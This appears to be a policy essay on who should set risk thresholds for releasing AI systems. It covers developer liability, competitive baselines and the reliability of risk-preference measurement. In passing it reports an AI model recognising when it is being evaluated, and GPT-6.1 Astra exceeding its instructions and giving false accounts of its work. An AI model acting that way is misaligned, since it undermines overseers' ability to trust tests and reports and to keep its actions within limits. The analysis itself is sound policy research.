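Defenders of letting developers set the thresholds can argue that the developer knows the most about the system, is liable if the system does harm, and can act faster than anyone else.

It is largely true that the developer knows most. Its staff have trained the model, seen its failures and run tests that outsiders cannot repeat. But governments know more about hostile groups, as Koessler and colleagues pointed out, and even a developer's knowledge of its own models has limits. Anthropic (2026) wrote in a February policy update that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As Mowshowitz noted, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it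 was being evaluated. This makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Expertise about a system is a reason to trust the developer's probabilities, but even perfect knowledge would give the developer no special authority over how much risk other people should bear. In the water works case, the company's engineers might show the committee that the true harm rate was 0.7%, not 1%. Ana and Ben should both accept the correction, but Ben would still vote against release because his limit is 0.5%. The engineers' knowledge of chemical dosing has no bearing on whether he should accept a higher limit.

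Liability looks more promising, because a company that pays for the harm it does has a reason to care about the people it might hurt. But a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a risk-neutral firm gains 10 from a release that goes well and can lose at most 100, its total assets. It will release the system as long as 10(1 − p) is at least 100p, which means accepting a chance of disaster of up to 9.1%. If the disaster would cost society 1,000 and a successful release is worth the same 10, a risk-neutral society would accept no more than 1.0%. The firm and society agree about the probabilities and have the same attitude to risk, but the firm's limit is about nine times as high because others bear nine-tenths of the loss.

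The firm would have to be extremely cautious to close the gap. If it weighted improvements by r(q) = q², its limit would fall from 9.1% to 4.7%. With Ben's weighting, r(q) = q⁴, the limit would fall to 2.4%, still more than twice the 1.0% that a risk-neutral society would accept. To match society's limit, the firm would need an exponent of nearly 10. A developer could therefore sincerely describe itself as very risk-averse and still release systems that a risk-neutral public would want it to hold back.

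In the example, the firm collects the whole benefit, which AI developers probably don't. If a successful release were worth 100 to society and the firm earned only 10 of that, society's limit would also be 9.1%, and the firm would choose it from self-interest. If courts could then make the firm pay the full 1,000, its limit would fall to 1.0%, and it would hold back systems that society wanted. For risk-neutral parties, a firm's limit matches society's when the firm bears the same share of the loss as it receives of the gain. This may be roughly true for ordinary product failures, where the customers who pay for a product are also the people who can sue. It is much less plausible for catastrophes. The victims may have no connection with the product, it may be impossible to prove which company's model a criminal used, and after a large enough disaster the company could not pay them or might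 no longer exist.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before its launch date, and few regulators could have acted on internal test results so quickly. But speed matters much less for choosing a limit, which can happen months earlier, than for applying it to a new model. A public body could set the limit beforehand and leave the developer to stop any release that exceeded it, as in Levy and Perl's two-stage scheme.

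A developer can also change its own rules quickly. Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026 and had revised it four times by 8 July. Some revisions strengthened outside checks. Version 3.2, for example, gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report. Others moved or narrowed earlier commitments. Version 3.4 revised the threshold for automated AI research and required Anthropic to show fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic published its reasons for each change. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, so nobody who might suffer from a looser limit has a vote.

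### Competition and moving baselines

Developers can also argue, without claiming to be the best judges of risk, that a strict limit may do no good if only one company adopts it. Anthropic gave this as its reason for abandoning the unconditional promise. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

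A simple case shows why the argument has force. Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models, and releasing either one would raise the yearly probability of a devastating cyberattack from 1% to 5%. Attackers need only one such model, so releasing the second would add no further risk. If B is going to release its model regardless, the probability will be 5% even if A holds back, so A would lose money and influence without protecting anyone.

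But B can reason in the same way. Each company's marginal risk is zero given that the other will release, so both models pass a test of marginal risk, and the public faces a 5% risk when it could have faced 1%. Anthropic's definition of a marginal risk analysis refers to risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. If the company takes that word seriously, it excludes this case, because B's release is avoidable if B would have waited for A. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a rival would have waited, and each company has a commercial reason to assume that its rival would not.

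The argument is also strongest for misuse, where a criminal can switch to another company's model. GPT-6.1 Astra's problems, exceeding its instructions and giving false accounts of its work, harm people through the tasks its own users give it, and a worse model elsewhere does not make those tasks safer. At most, holding the model back would have sent some users to a rival. It did not stop OpenAI from competing, since the company had a successor on sale within two months.

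Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. If it has a highly capable model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until there is a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them. Neither commitment covers the case where rivals are close behind and at least one lacks strong safety measures, which is when the pressure to loosen standards is greatest. In that case, the company promises only to strongly consider a pause.

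OpenAI reserved a similar freedom in 2025. It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

A check of that kind has a weakness when several companies apply it repeatedly, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1%, and every company follows a rule that a new model may add at most half a percentage point to the risk from the models already available. If each release adds the maximum, the first takes the total to 1.5% and the tenth takes it to 6%, although every model has passed. A society that would have refused a single system that raised the risk from 1%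 to 6% has then accepted the same increase in ten steps, without anyone deciding that 6% was acceptable.

A developer can prevent this by fixing the baseline. Anthropic does something similar in its capability threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. The test is whether a well-resourced team could do with the model what would otherwise require a world-leading specialist, and a footnote gives a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". Rivals' later releases don't change this baseline. But a fixed baseline also has a drawback. If other companies have already used up the permitted increase, a new model that adds no risk may fail, even though holding it back would protect nobody.

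Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. If every developer did so, the public could at least see the total risk rising. Somebody would still have to set a limit on that total, and a single company cannot, because the total depends on what all of them release. The competition argument is therefore a much better reason for a limit that binds every developer than for letting each choose its own. Anthropic comes close to this conclusion, writing that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and determine which of their safety arguments are adequate.

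## Whether a person's risk attitude can be measured

Instead of letting developers choose the risk attitude alone, a public body could try to find out how much risk people would take and set the limit accordingly. This assumes that each person has a risk attitude that someone else can measure. Researchers have designed many tasks and questionnaires, called elicitation methods, to measure risk attitudes. Since the 1960s, they have repeatedly found that different methods give different answers for the same person.

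### How the main methods work

The best-known task is the list of paired lotteries in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002). Participants see ten rows and choose between option A and option B in each. A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and B pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row, each option has a 10% chance of paying its higher prize. That chance rises by ten percentage points with each row and reaches 100% in the tenth. The experimenter then picks one row at random, plays the lottery the participant chose in that row, and pays out the prize.

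Most people start with A and switch to B somewhere down the list. Someone who considers only average winnings picks A four times, because B has the higher average from the fifth row on. Anyone who picks A more often is giving up some average winnings for safety.

Suppose a participant picks A in the first six rows and B in the last four. Her γ must then make A worth more in row six and B worth more in row seven. At γ = 0.5, the utility function is 2√c. In row six, A is worth 0.6 × 2√2 + 0.4 × 2√1.6, or 2.71, and B is worth 2.61. In row seven, A is worth 2.74 and B is worth 2.94. So 0.5 fits her answers, as does any other value between 0.41 and 0.68. The table gives the range of γ for each possible answer and the share of Holt and Laury's participants who gave it.

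| Times A is picked | Range for γ | Share, prizes as above | Share, prizes 20 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | below −0.15 | 8% | 6% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3% | 11% |
| 9–10 | above 1.37 | 1% | 6% |

A negative γ means that the person seeks risk and will accept a lower average for a chance at a bigger prize.

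In a simpler task, people choose one of several lotteries. *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods* (Crosetto and Filippin, 2013), a working paper from Jena, uses a version in which each lottery is a coin toss. The first pays €4 either way, and the others pay €6 or €3, €8 or €2, €10 or €1, and €12 or nothing. Each step raises the average prize by 50 cents and lowers the worst outcome by €1. People understand this task easily, but it measures γ only roughly. Choosing the lottery that pays €8 or €2 puts γ between 0.38 and 0.67, while choosing the one that pays €6 or €3 puts it between 0.67 and 2.

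In the balloon task, the participant pumps up a balloon on a screen and earns a small amount with each pump. She can stop whenever she likes and keep the money, but if the balloon bursts she loses all of it. Experimenters originally gave no hint of when it would burst, so the task measured guesses about the balloon as well as attitudes to risk. The bomb task avoids this problem. One of 100 boxes contains a bomb, and the participant decides how many boxes, k, to collect. Each box earns 20 cents, unless the bomb is among those collected, in which case she gets nothing. Her expected utility is proportional to (100 − k) × k^(1 − γ), which is highest when

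1 − γ = k / (100 − k).

Someone who collects 50 boxes has a γ of 0, someone who collects 40 has a γ of 0.33, and someone who collects 60 has a γ of −0.5.

The quickest way to measure a person's risk attitude is to ask. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, has people rate themselves from 0, for someone who tries to avoid risks, to 10, for someone fully prepared to take them. Many economists distrust such answers because nothing is at stake, but IZA World of Labor's review *Measuring individual risk preferences* finds little evidence that paid tasks are generally better than self-ratings. Self-ratings are still hard to use for setting a threshold, because nobody knows how to convert a rating such as 4 out of 10 into a value of γ.

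### What happens when researchers compare tasks

Crosetto and Filippin gave 444 people, mostly students, one of five tasks each. Besides the tasks above, they used an investment task, in which participants put any part of €4 into a gamble that pays two and a half times the stake or nothing. All the participants also rated themselves, and the five groups had similar average ratings, between 5.0 and 5.3, but their γs differed. The fitted values come from a model that allows for mistakes.

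| Task | Median γ | Fitted γ, men | Fitted γ, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired lotteries | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Single choice | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Bomb | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Investment | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Balloon | −0.35 | −0.13 | −0.03 |

The balloon result is the least reliable. The computer burst every balloon at 62 pumps, so the experimenters never learned how far the boldest participants would have gone. The prizes were also half as large as in the other tasks. Even without this result, the median γ in one task is nearly three times that in another.

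Whether women are more risk-averse than men also depends on the task. Crosetto and Filippin found a clear difference in the single-choice, investment and balloon tasks and none in the paired lotteries or the bomb task. They suspect that a sure amount of money becomes a reference point, so anything less feels like a loss, and that men and women differ in how much they mind losses. An official asking whether women would prefer a stricter limit could get either answer, depending on the task they chose.

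Different people took each of the Jena tasks, so the study cannot show whether individuals are consistent across tasks. *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* (Holzmeister and Stefan, 2020) reports an experiment in which 198 students in Innsbruck took four tasks each. The fitted γ was 0.39 for a single choice among lotteries, 0.60 for the paired lotteries, 0.63 for the bomb task, and 0.84 for a series of choices between a fixed gamble and rising sure amounts. In Jena, the bomb task had given a γ of about 0.3. Unless students in the two towns differ that much, researchers cannot simply measure each task's bias and subtract it.

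Holzmeister and Stefan then compared each student's answers across the six possible pairs of tasks, and counted a pair as consistent if the two ranges for γ overlapped. The average student was consistent in 2.8 of the six pairs, while simulated students who chose at random averaged 1.3. The researchers also simulated students by drawing each answer independently from the real answers to that task, so that a simulated student's answers in different tasks were unrelated. These students were about as consistent as the real ones. The ranking of real students was somewhat consistent across tasks, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.37, but not enough to predict one person's answer in one task from her answer in another.

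The largest test of this kind is *The risk elicitation puzzle* (2017), in which Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 people six behavioural tasks. They checked whether each person was equally risk-averse in absolute terms from task to task, whether people kept the same rank order, and whether a fitted model gave each person similar parameters. The model was cumulative prospect theory, which has separate parameters for how people value gains and losses and how they weight probabilities. Attitudes were inconsistent on all three measures. According to Holzmeister and Stefan, the differences remained after Pedroni and colleagues allowed for measurement error and numeracy.

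Pedroni and colleagues also found that the same person's choices might fit expected utility theory in one task and prospect theory in another. This apparent switching makes it even harder to separate a person's γ from the extra weight they put on bad outcomes.

### Stability over time and agreement between measures

Most of these experiments took place in a single session with students. For *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) used long-running surveys instead. They combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 respondents and sorted the measures into self-ratings, behavioural tasks and reports of how often people do risky things such as drinking or gambling. For each type, they estimated reliability (the share of the differences between people that is not random error) and the average correlation between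 two measures of that type.

| Type of measure | Reliability | Average correlation within the type |
|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency of risky acts | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The self-ratings were nearly as stable as measures of personality. The behavioural tasks were much less stable, and about three-quarters of the differences they show between people are noise. Measures of different types hardly agreed, with correlations of about 0.1 or less. The average correlation across all pairs of measures was 0.17.

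The figure for behavioural tasks is based on much less evidence than the other two, since only 1,674 of the 74,264 correlations over time came from such tasks. High reliability can also reflect something other than a stable risk attitude. Reports of smoking had a reliability of 0.91, the highest of any domain, compared with only 0.18 for reports of unethical behaviour, but people who smoke every year may be addicted rather than fond of risk.

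Neither type of measure gives a public body a reliable γ for an individual. The behavioural tasks produce a γ but do not measure individuals reliably, while the self-ratings, which are fairly reliable, do not produce one. The two types of measure barely agree, so one cannot replace the other.

### Noise, domains or no stable attitude

Noise must be part of the explanation. In an earlier experiment, Crosetto and Filippin had people do the bomb task five times. The average correlation between rounds was only 0.35, and just 30% of participants kept their choices within ten boxes of each other. Since repeating the same task minutes later gives such a low correlation, low correlations between different tasks are not surprising. Some participants may have varied their choices on purpose, out of boredom or to spread their bets.

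Researchers can average out random scatter around people's real attitudes by asking more questions, but noise can also push everybody's answers in one direction, and more questions don't remove that bias. A participant who flipped a coin in every row of Holt and Laury's list would pick A five times on average, which corresponds to a γ between 0.15 and 0.41 in the table above. More generally, *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) describes experiments by Enke and Graeber in which people who were unsure drifted towards middling answers.

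In *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023) explain how mistakes can look like risk attitudes. Someone who always wants the higher average payoff, but sometimes chooses wrongly, should prefer a coin toss for $85 or $20 to one for $60 or $40, so a mistake makes her look cautious. If the choice is instead between $80 or $20 and $65 or $40, she should take the second toss, and a mistake makes her look bold. In Holt and Laury's list, the riskier option usually has the higher average, so mistakes tend to look like risk aversion. In a card game that psychologists often use, mistakes tend to look like risk seeking instead.

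Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, reported an experiment in which 97 students made a risky choice, practised for 24 rounds with dice, and chose again. When students chose from lists of paired lotteries, those who made mistakes in recording their practice results were more likely to end up looking more risk-averse. This link did not appear when students made a single choice among lotteries.

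Noise can make people with stable risk attitudes look inconsistent. Suppose everybody slightly prefers a safe bet to a risky one. They choose the safe bet 90% of the time. Putting a value on each bet is harder, so they value the safe one more highly only 60% of the time. An experimenter would see a gap of 30 percentage points, though nobody's preference had changed. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) worked out which gaps noise alone could produce. Of 323 earlier experiments that compared choices with valuations, only 20% had results statistically distinguishable from what stable preferences and noise could produce.

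But that test is weak. O'Donoghue and colleagues ran a stronger one on newer data, in which the same people both made choices and stated values, and rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of results. This test assumes that noise and differences between people are normally distributed, so some of the rejections may have occurred because that assumption is false. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that the reliability of the measures explained less than 1% of the variation in how well the measures agreed with each other. If noise were the main reason for disagreement, reliable measures should agree much better than unreliable ones.

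Another explanation is that a person's risk attitude varies by domain. Someone may keep all her savings in the bank and still ride a motorbike. Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures agreed better when they concerned the same domain, which supports this explanation. Frey and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion in 2017 using 39 measures. According to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, average correlations between types of measure were only 0.03 to 0.13, but a statistical model identified a general tendency to take risks underlying them. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that this general factor accounted for 61% of the variation the model explained. Seven narrower factors, for areas such as health, traffic and money lotteries, accounted for the rest. Among 109 people who repeated the tests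 six months later, scores on the general factor correlated at 0.85 with their earlier scores.

Differences between domains cannot explain why two lottery tasks, each for a few euros, give different measures of the same person's risk attitude. Holzmeister and Stefan asked the students in their study whether each task felt like investing, gambling or buying insurance. Students were no more consistent between tasks they put in the same category than between tasks they put in different ones, although three categories make this a crude test.

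The remaining possibility is that people have no stable risk attitude to measure. Pedroni and colleagues suggested that people may construct their preferences when asked for them. Holzmeister and Stefan had students rate how risky their own choice was, from 1 to 7, after each task. On average, students gave higher ratings in the tasks where they had taken more risk. Students who were better with numbers, or who understood the tasks better, were no more consistent. Holzmeister and Stefan concluded that the students had deliberately chosen different levels of risk and that it would be wrong to call this inconsistent. In their view, at least one of two common assumptions must be dropped: that people have stable preferences, or that equivalent ways of asking for a preference give the same ranking, which economists call procedure invariance.

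Their evidence makes simple confusion less likely, but it doesn't show that the students would stand by four different attitudes to risk. A student could notice that she had taken a bigger gamble in one task than in another and still want to change one of her answers if somebody pointed out the mismatch.

The general factor that Frey and colleagues found is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have no lasting risk attitude, but it shows up more clearly in questionnaires than in behavioural tasks. Most plausibly, people differ in a broad and fairly stable willingness to take risks, which any single lottery task measures poorly. Measuring this willingness can show that Ben is more cautious than most people, but not whether his limit should be 0.5% or 1%.

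### How far the choice of method would move a threshold

In the release example, releasing an AI system raises society's resources by 10% or, with probability p, cuts them to a tenth. To quantify the problem, the table shows the highest acceptable p for the fitted γs from Innsbruck and the medians from Jena.

| Task | γ | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|
| Innsbruck, single choice | 0.39 | 7.4% |
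| Innsbruck, paired lotteries | 0.60 | 6.1% |
| Innsbruck, bomb | 0.63 | 5.9% |
| Innsbruck, gamble or sure amount | 0.84 | 4.8% |
| Jena, balloon | −0.35 | 12.6% |
| Jena, investment | 0.25 | 8.3% |
| Jena, bomb | 0.33 | 7.7% |
| Jena, single choice | 0.67 | 5.7% |
| Jena, paired lotteries | 0.68 | 5.6% |

The four Innsbruck limits come from the same 198 people. A system with a 7% risk of disaster would pass if officials used the single-choice task and fail if they used any of the other three. Across both towns, the highest limit is 2.6 times the lowest. If the disaster left society with a hundredth of its resources instead of a tenth, the limits would range from 2.9% to 12.1%, a factor of about four.

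These are averages over many people, and an individual's result is even less certain. Suppose γ averages 0.6 in a city, and one resident's answers to a lottery task put hers at 1.0, which implies a limit of 4.0%. If only a quarter of the measured differences between people are real, as Bagaïni and colleagues' figure for behavioural tasks suggests, the best estimate of her γ is 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.7, and her limit would be 5.5%.

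Laboratory values of γ differ much more from the values economists use for large risks than they do from one task to another. Every γ in the table is below 1, whereas Jones's calculations for AI used values up to 3. In the release example, γ = 3 gives a limit of 0.175%. An official who took γ from the Innsbruck paired lotteries would accept about 35 times as much risk.

Part of the reason may be the size of the prizes. When Holt and Laury made all the prizes 90 times as large, so that B paid $346.50 or $9, participants picked A 7.2 times on average, up from 5.3. Six of the 18 participants picked A in every row where B could have paid $9, which implies a γ above 1.37 and a limit below 2.5%. The average fell back to 5.5 when the small prizes were restored, so practice is unlikely to explain the change. If relative risk aversion were constant, multiplying every prize by 90 would have made no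 difference.

In Holt and Laury's experiment, larger prizes made people more cautious only when the money was real. People who were asked to imagine the larger prizes chose much as they had for a few dollars. Questions about catastrophes are always hypothetical, so people who answer them may underestimate how cautious they would be.

The estimate of γ also depends on whether it applies to the prize or to a person's total wealth. Participants in these experiments picked A about five times when only a few dollars were at stake. By Holt and Laury's calculation, that implies a risk aversion of about 0.2 per dollar. If someone with $10,000 judged gambles by their effect on her total wealth, her γ would have to be 0.2 × 10,000, or 2,000, and no conceivable AI system would be safe enough for her. The economist Matthew Rabin raised this objection in 2000. Researchers get values like 0.6 by treating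 the prize as if it were all the participant had. In the release example, γ applies to everything society has, and experiments with a few euros can't show how people would weigh losses on that scale.

Finally, the participants gambled for themselves with an experimenter's money and could not make a stranger worse off. The 14 domains in Bagaïni and colleagues' data include driving, which endangers others, but not decisions about how much risk a whole population should bear. If Ben picked A exactly four times in the paired-lottery test, he would count as risk-neutral, but he could still refuse to take a 1-in-100 chance of poisoning his neighbours.

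## Preference reversals and framing effects

Experiments on preference reversal give officials reason to doubt that a person whose γ varies between tasks would still rank real options the same way however she was asked. In these experiments, people choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets like this one:

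- the safer bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
- the bolder bet: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The safer bet is worth $3.95 on average and the bolder one $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students picked one bet from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price they would accept for it. They had picked the safer bet about half the time, and in 83% of those cases they asked a higher price for the bolder one. When they had picked the bolder bet, they asked more for the safer one only 6% of the time.

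Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who price an attractive bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough. The safer bet's prize is $4, so starting there can't lead to a large error. The riskier bet's prize is $16, and many people who start there stop well above the bet's expected value of $3.94. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. One student defended his price for another risky bet by noting that it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter reminded him that his chance of winning was 7 in 36, he replied, "I'm afraid I wasn't thinking of the 7 to 29".

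In a second experiment, students named the most they would pay for each bet, which lowered their prices for the bolder bets. In a third, 14 students played for real money. They made each choice and set each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then set up a game on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer and players betting their own money (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). Seven of the 44 people who finished it were casino dealers.

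| Experiment | Picked the safer bet, priced the bolder one higher | Picked the bolder bet, priced the safer one higher |
|---|---|---|
| Students, imaginary stakes, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| Students, imaginary stakes, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| Students, real money, selling prices | 56% | 11% |
| Casino players, real money, selling prices | 81% | 10% |

Each percentage is a share of the cases in which people had picked the bet named first.

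The casino game also included bets that lost money on average, which players could pay the dealer to take away. If people set a price by starting from the largest amount at stake, they should exaggerate how bad the bolder bet is here. In 76% of the cases where players had picked the bolder of two bad bets, they priced it as the worse one. A simple love of gambling would have had the opposite effect on their prices.

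Noise is a poor explanation for these reversals, although O'Donoghue and colleagues showed that it can make people with stable preferences look inconsistent. The 173 students' choices split evenly between the safer and bolder bets, but they put a higher price on the safer bet only 12% of the time. If prices and choices were both noisy measures of one true preference, nearly all the students must have preferred the bolder bets but chosen between the bets essentially at random. Yet they rated the strength of their preferences at 2.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and their preferences were just as strong in the choices they later reversed.

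In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) said they designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They tested whether weak incentives, confusion or the way the experimenters had asked for prices caused the reversals. Students who had picked the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one 56% of the time when nothing was at stake and 70% of the time when they played for money.

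### Which assumption fails

If a person prices a bet at C, procedure invariance requires her to choose the bet over any sure sum smaller than C, choose any sure sum larger than C over the bet, and be indifferent between the bet and a sure C.

Suppose a woman picks the safer bet over the bolder one but prices the safer at $3.50 and the bolder at $5. The contradiction arises in three steps:

1. By procedure invariance, the bolder bet is worth exactly $5 to her and the safer one exactly $3.50.
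2. She prefers $5 to $3.50.
3. If her preferences are transitive, meaning that they never run in a circle, she prefers the bolder bet to the safer one.

But she picked the safer bet. We can safely assume she prefers more money to less, so her responses violate either procedure invariance or transitivity.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, found a way to tell which. They also had people choose between each bet and a sure sum between the two prices, such as $4 in the example.

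| $4 or the bolder bet? | $4 or the safer bet? | What went wrong | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolder bet | $4 | Preferences run in a circle | 10% |
| $4 | $4 | Price of the bolder bet too high | 66% |
| Bolder bet | Safer bet | Price of the safer bet too low | 6% |
| $4 | Safer bet | Both prices wrong | 18% |

In 90% of reversals, the choices were transitive but procedure invariance failed, meaning that people valued a bet differently when pricing it than when choosing. They usually overpriced the riskier bet, for example by pricing it at $5 but choosing a sure $4 over it. This was more than ten times as common as underpricing the safer bet, an imbalance that random errors would not produce.

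### Two systems for the water works

Suppose two companies each offer the city an AI system for its water works, and the city can install only one. Neither system poses a risk of poisoning. The first, Steady, has a 99% chance of saving the city $4 million and a 1% chance of costing it $1 million. The second, Bold, has a 33% chance of saving $16 million and a 67% chance of costing $2 million. These are the 1971 bets with the stakes changed from dollars to millions of dollars.

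The city asks a panel of residents to accept one system and reject the other. The panel accepts Steady because it will almost certainly work.

Both companies then ask for more time, and each month of waiting costs the city $500,000 in temporary staff. Officials ask the panel, separately for each system, how long a delay it would pay for before giving up. The panel would wait seven months for Steady and twelve for Bold. An official who saw only these answers would conclude that the panel preferred Bold. A panel that went by averages would wait just under eight months for either system. Waiting twelve months for Bold would cost $6 million, but the system is worth only $3.94 million on average. The panel may have started from the $16 million, which would pay for 32 months, and not adjusted down far enough.

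Officials could check the answer of twelve months by offering the panel a choice between Bold and a $5 million grant. If the panel takes the grant, the answer overstated how much the panel values Bold.

Each question an official might ask corresponds to one of the experimenters' methods.

| Official question | Method |
|---|---|
| Which of these systems should the city install? | Choice, side by side |
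| Does this system pass? | Choice, with one system judged alone |
| How long a delay would you pay for to get it? | Buying price |
| How much would the city have to pay you to give it up? | Selling price |
| What is the highest harm rate you would accept? | A price stated as a probability |

A panel that picks one bet but offers a higher buying price for the other is not necessarily inconsistent. Buyers subtract the price from whatever they win, and Lichtenstein and Slovic acknowledge that some utility curves could then justify the reversal. This explanation does not apply to selling prices, which produced more reversals.

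The last row of the table shows how a committee sets a deployment gate. After the casino experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people give too much weight to information in the same units as the answer. If so, a panel that has to name a delay will think mostly about the size of the benefits, while one that has to name a harm rate will think mostly about probabilities and too little about how bad the harm would be. This is a conjecture, since participants in the gambling experiments did not have to name a harm rate.

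### Lives saved and lives lost

Choices can also change when only the wording does. In the disease problem from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) told students that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the sure programme. A second group chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure programme.

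Every programme saves 200 people on average, so the first group looks risk-averse and the second looks risk-seeking. Both groups face the same outcomes and probabilities, so no value of γ or weighting function applied to the number of people alive at the end can fit both results. Tversky and Kahneman explain the difference by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that the wording moves that point. People tend to avoid risk when they see gains and seek it when they see losses.

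The effect has held up, though it is smaller than first reported. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) gave the problem to 6,271 people in 36 samples and found an effect in the same direction as the original but about half as large. In the *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey*, conducted during the COVID-19 pandemic, people in 42 countries chose the sure programme 66% of the time when they read about lives saved and 37% when they read about deaths.

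Critics have pointed out that the two descriptions are incomplete. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean at least 200. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this on 1,697 American adults in scenarios about a disease, a drought, a wildfire and an investment. The table shows how many chose the sure option.

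| Description | In terms of gains | In terms of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Usual wording | 76% | 52% |
| Both outcomes spelled out | 75% | 65% |

Complete descriptions reduced the gap from 24 percentage points to 10. Most people took the sure option in each of the four cases, so framing need not change what the majority wants. Different people read each version, so DeKay's results cannot identify who would have switched. But a gap of 10 points between randomly assigned groups suggests that at least a tenth of people would have answered differently under the other wording, which could easily decide a close vote.

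Descriptions of safeguards have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman report an experiment on a hypothetical vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked it better when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally likely strains than when it was described as working in half of all cases. By the same logic, a developer could make a safeguard more appealing by saying it stops all attacks of one of two equally common types, rather than half of all attacks.

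### Judging systems alone or side by side

A deployment gate normally tests one system at a time, and people sometimes rank options differently when they see them together than when they see them separately. Hsee (1998) asked people to judge two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw only one set judged the smaller set more favourably, but the order reversed when people saw both. Hsee argues that people judging an option alone rely on features that are easy to assess, even if those features matter less. Broken pieces are easy to recognise as a flaw, but it is hard to tell whether 24 pieces is a lot without another set for comparison.

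The result for options judged alone has replicated well. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025) summarises a 403-person replication of three of Hsee's studies, in which people valued the lesser option more highly each time. The evidence that this preference reverses when people see both options was weaker.

Safety reports could mislead a committee in the same way. Suppose one system passed all 24 of its tests. Another passed the same 24 and seven harder ones, but failed three more that the first system never took. The first report looks cleaner on its own. Comparing the two reports shows that both systems passed every test they share, and that nobody knows how the first would do on the other ten. The comparison with dinnerware is imperfect, because the owner can throw away a broken plate, while a failed safety test may be a reason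 to hold a system back.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *On preferring A to B while also preferring B to A* (2018) that people comparing two options side by side may give too much weight to a difference that will hardly affect them afterwards. He argues that neither judging options together nor judging them separately is reliable in general. Comparison alone also cannot settle whether an AI system should pass, because the better of two systems may still be too dangerous to release.

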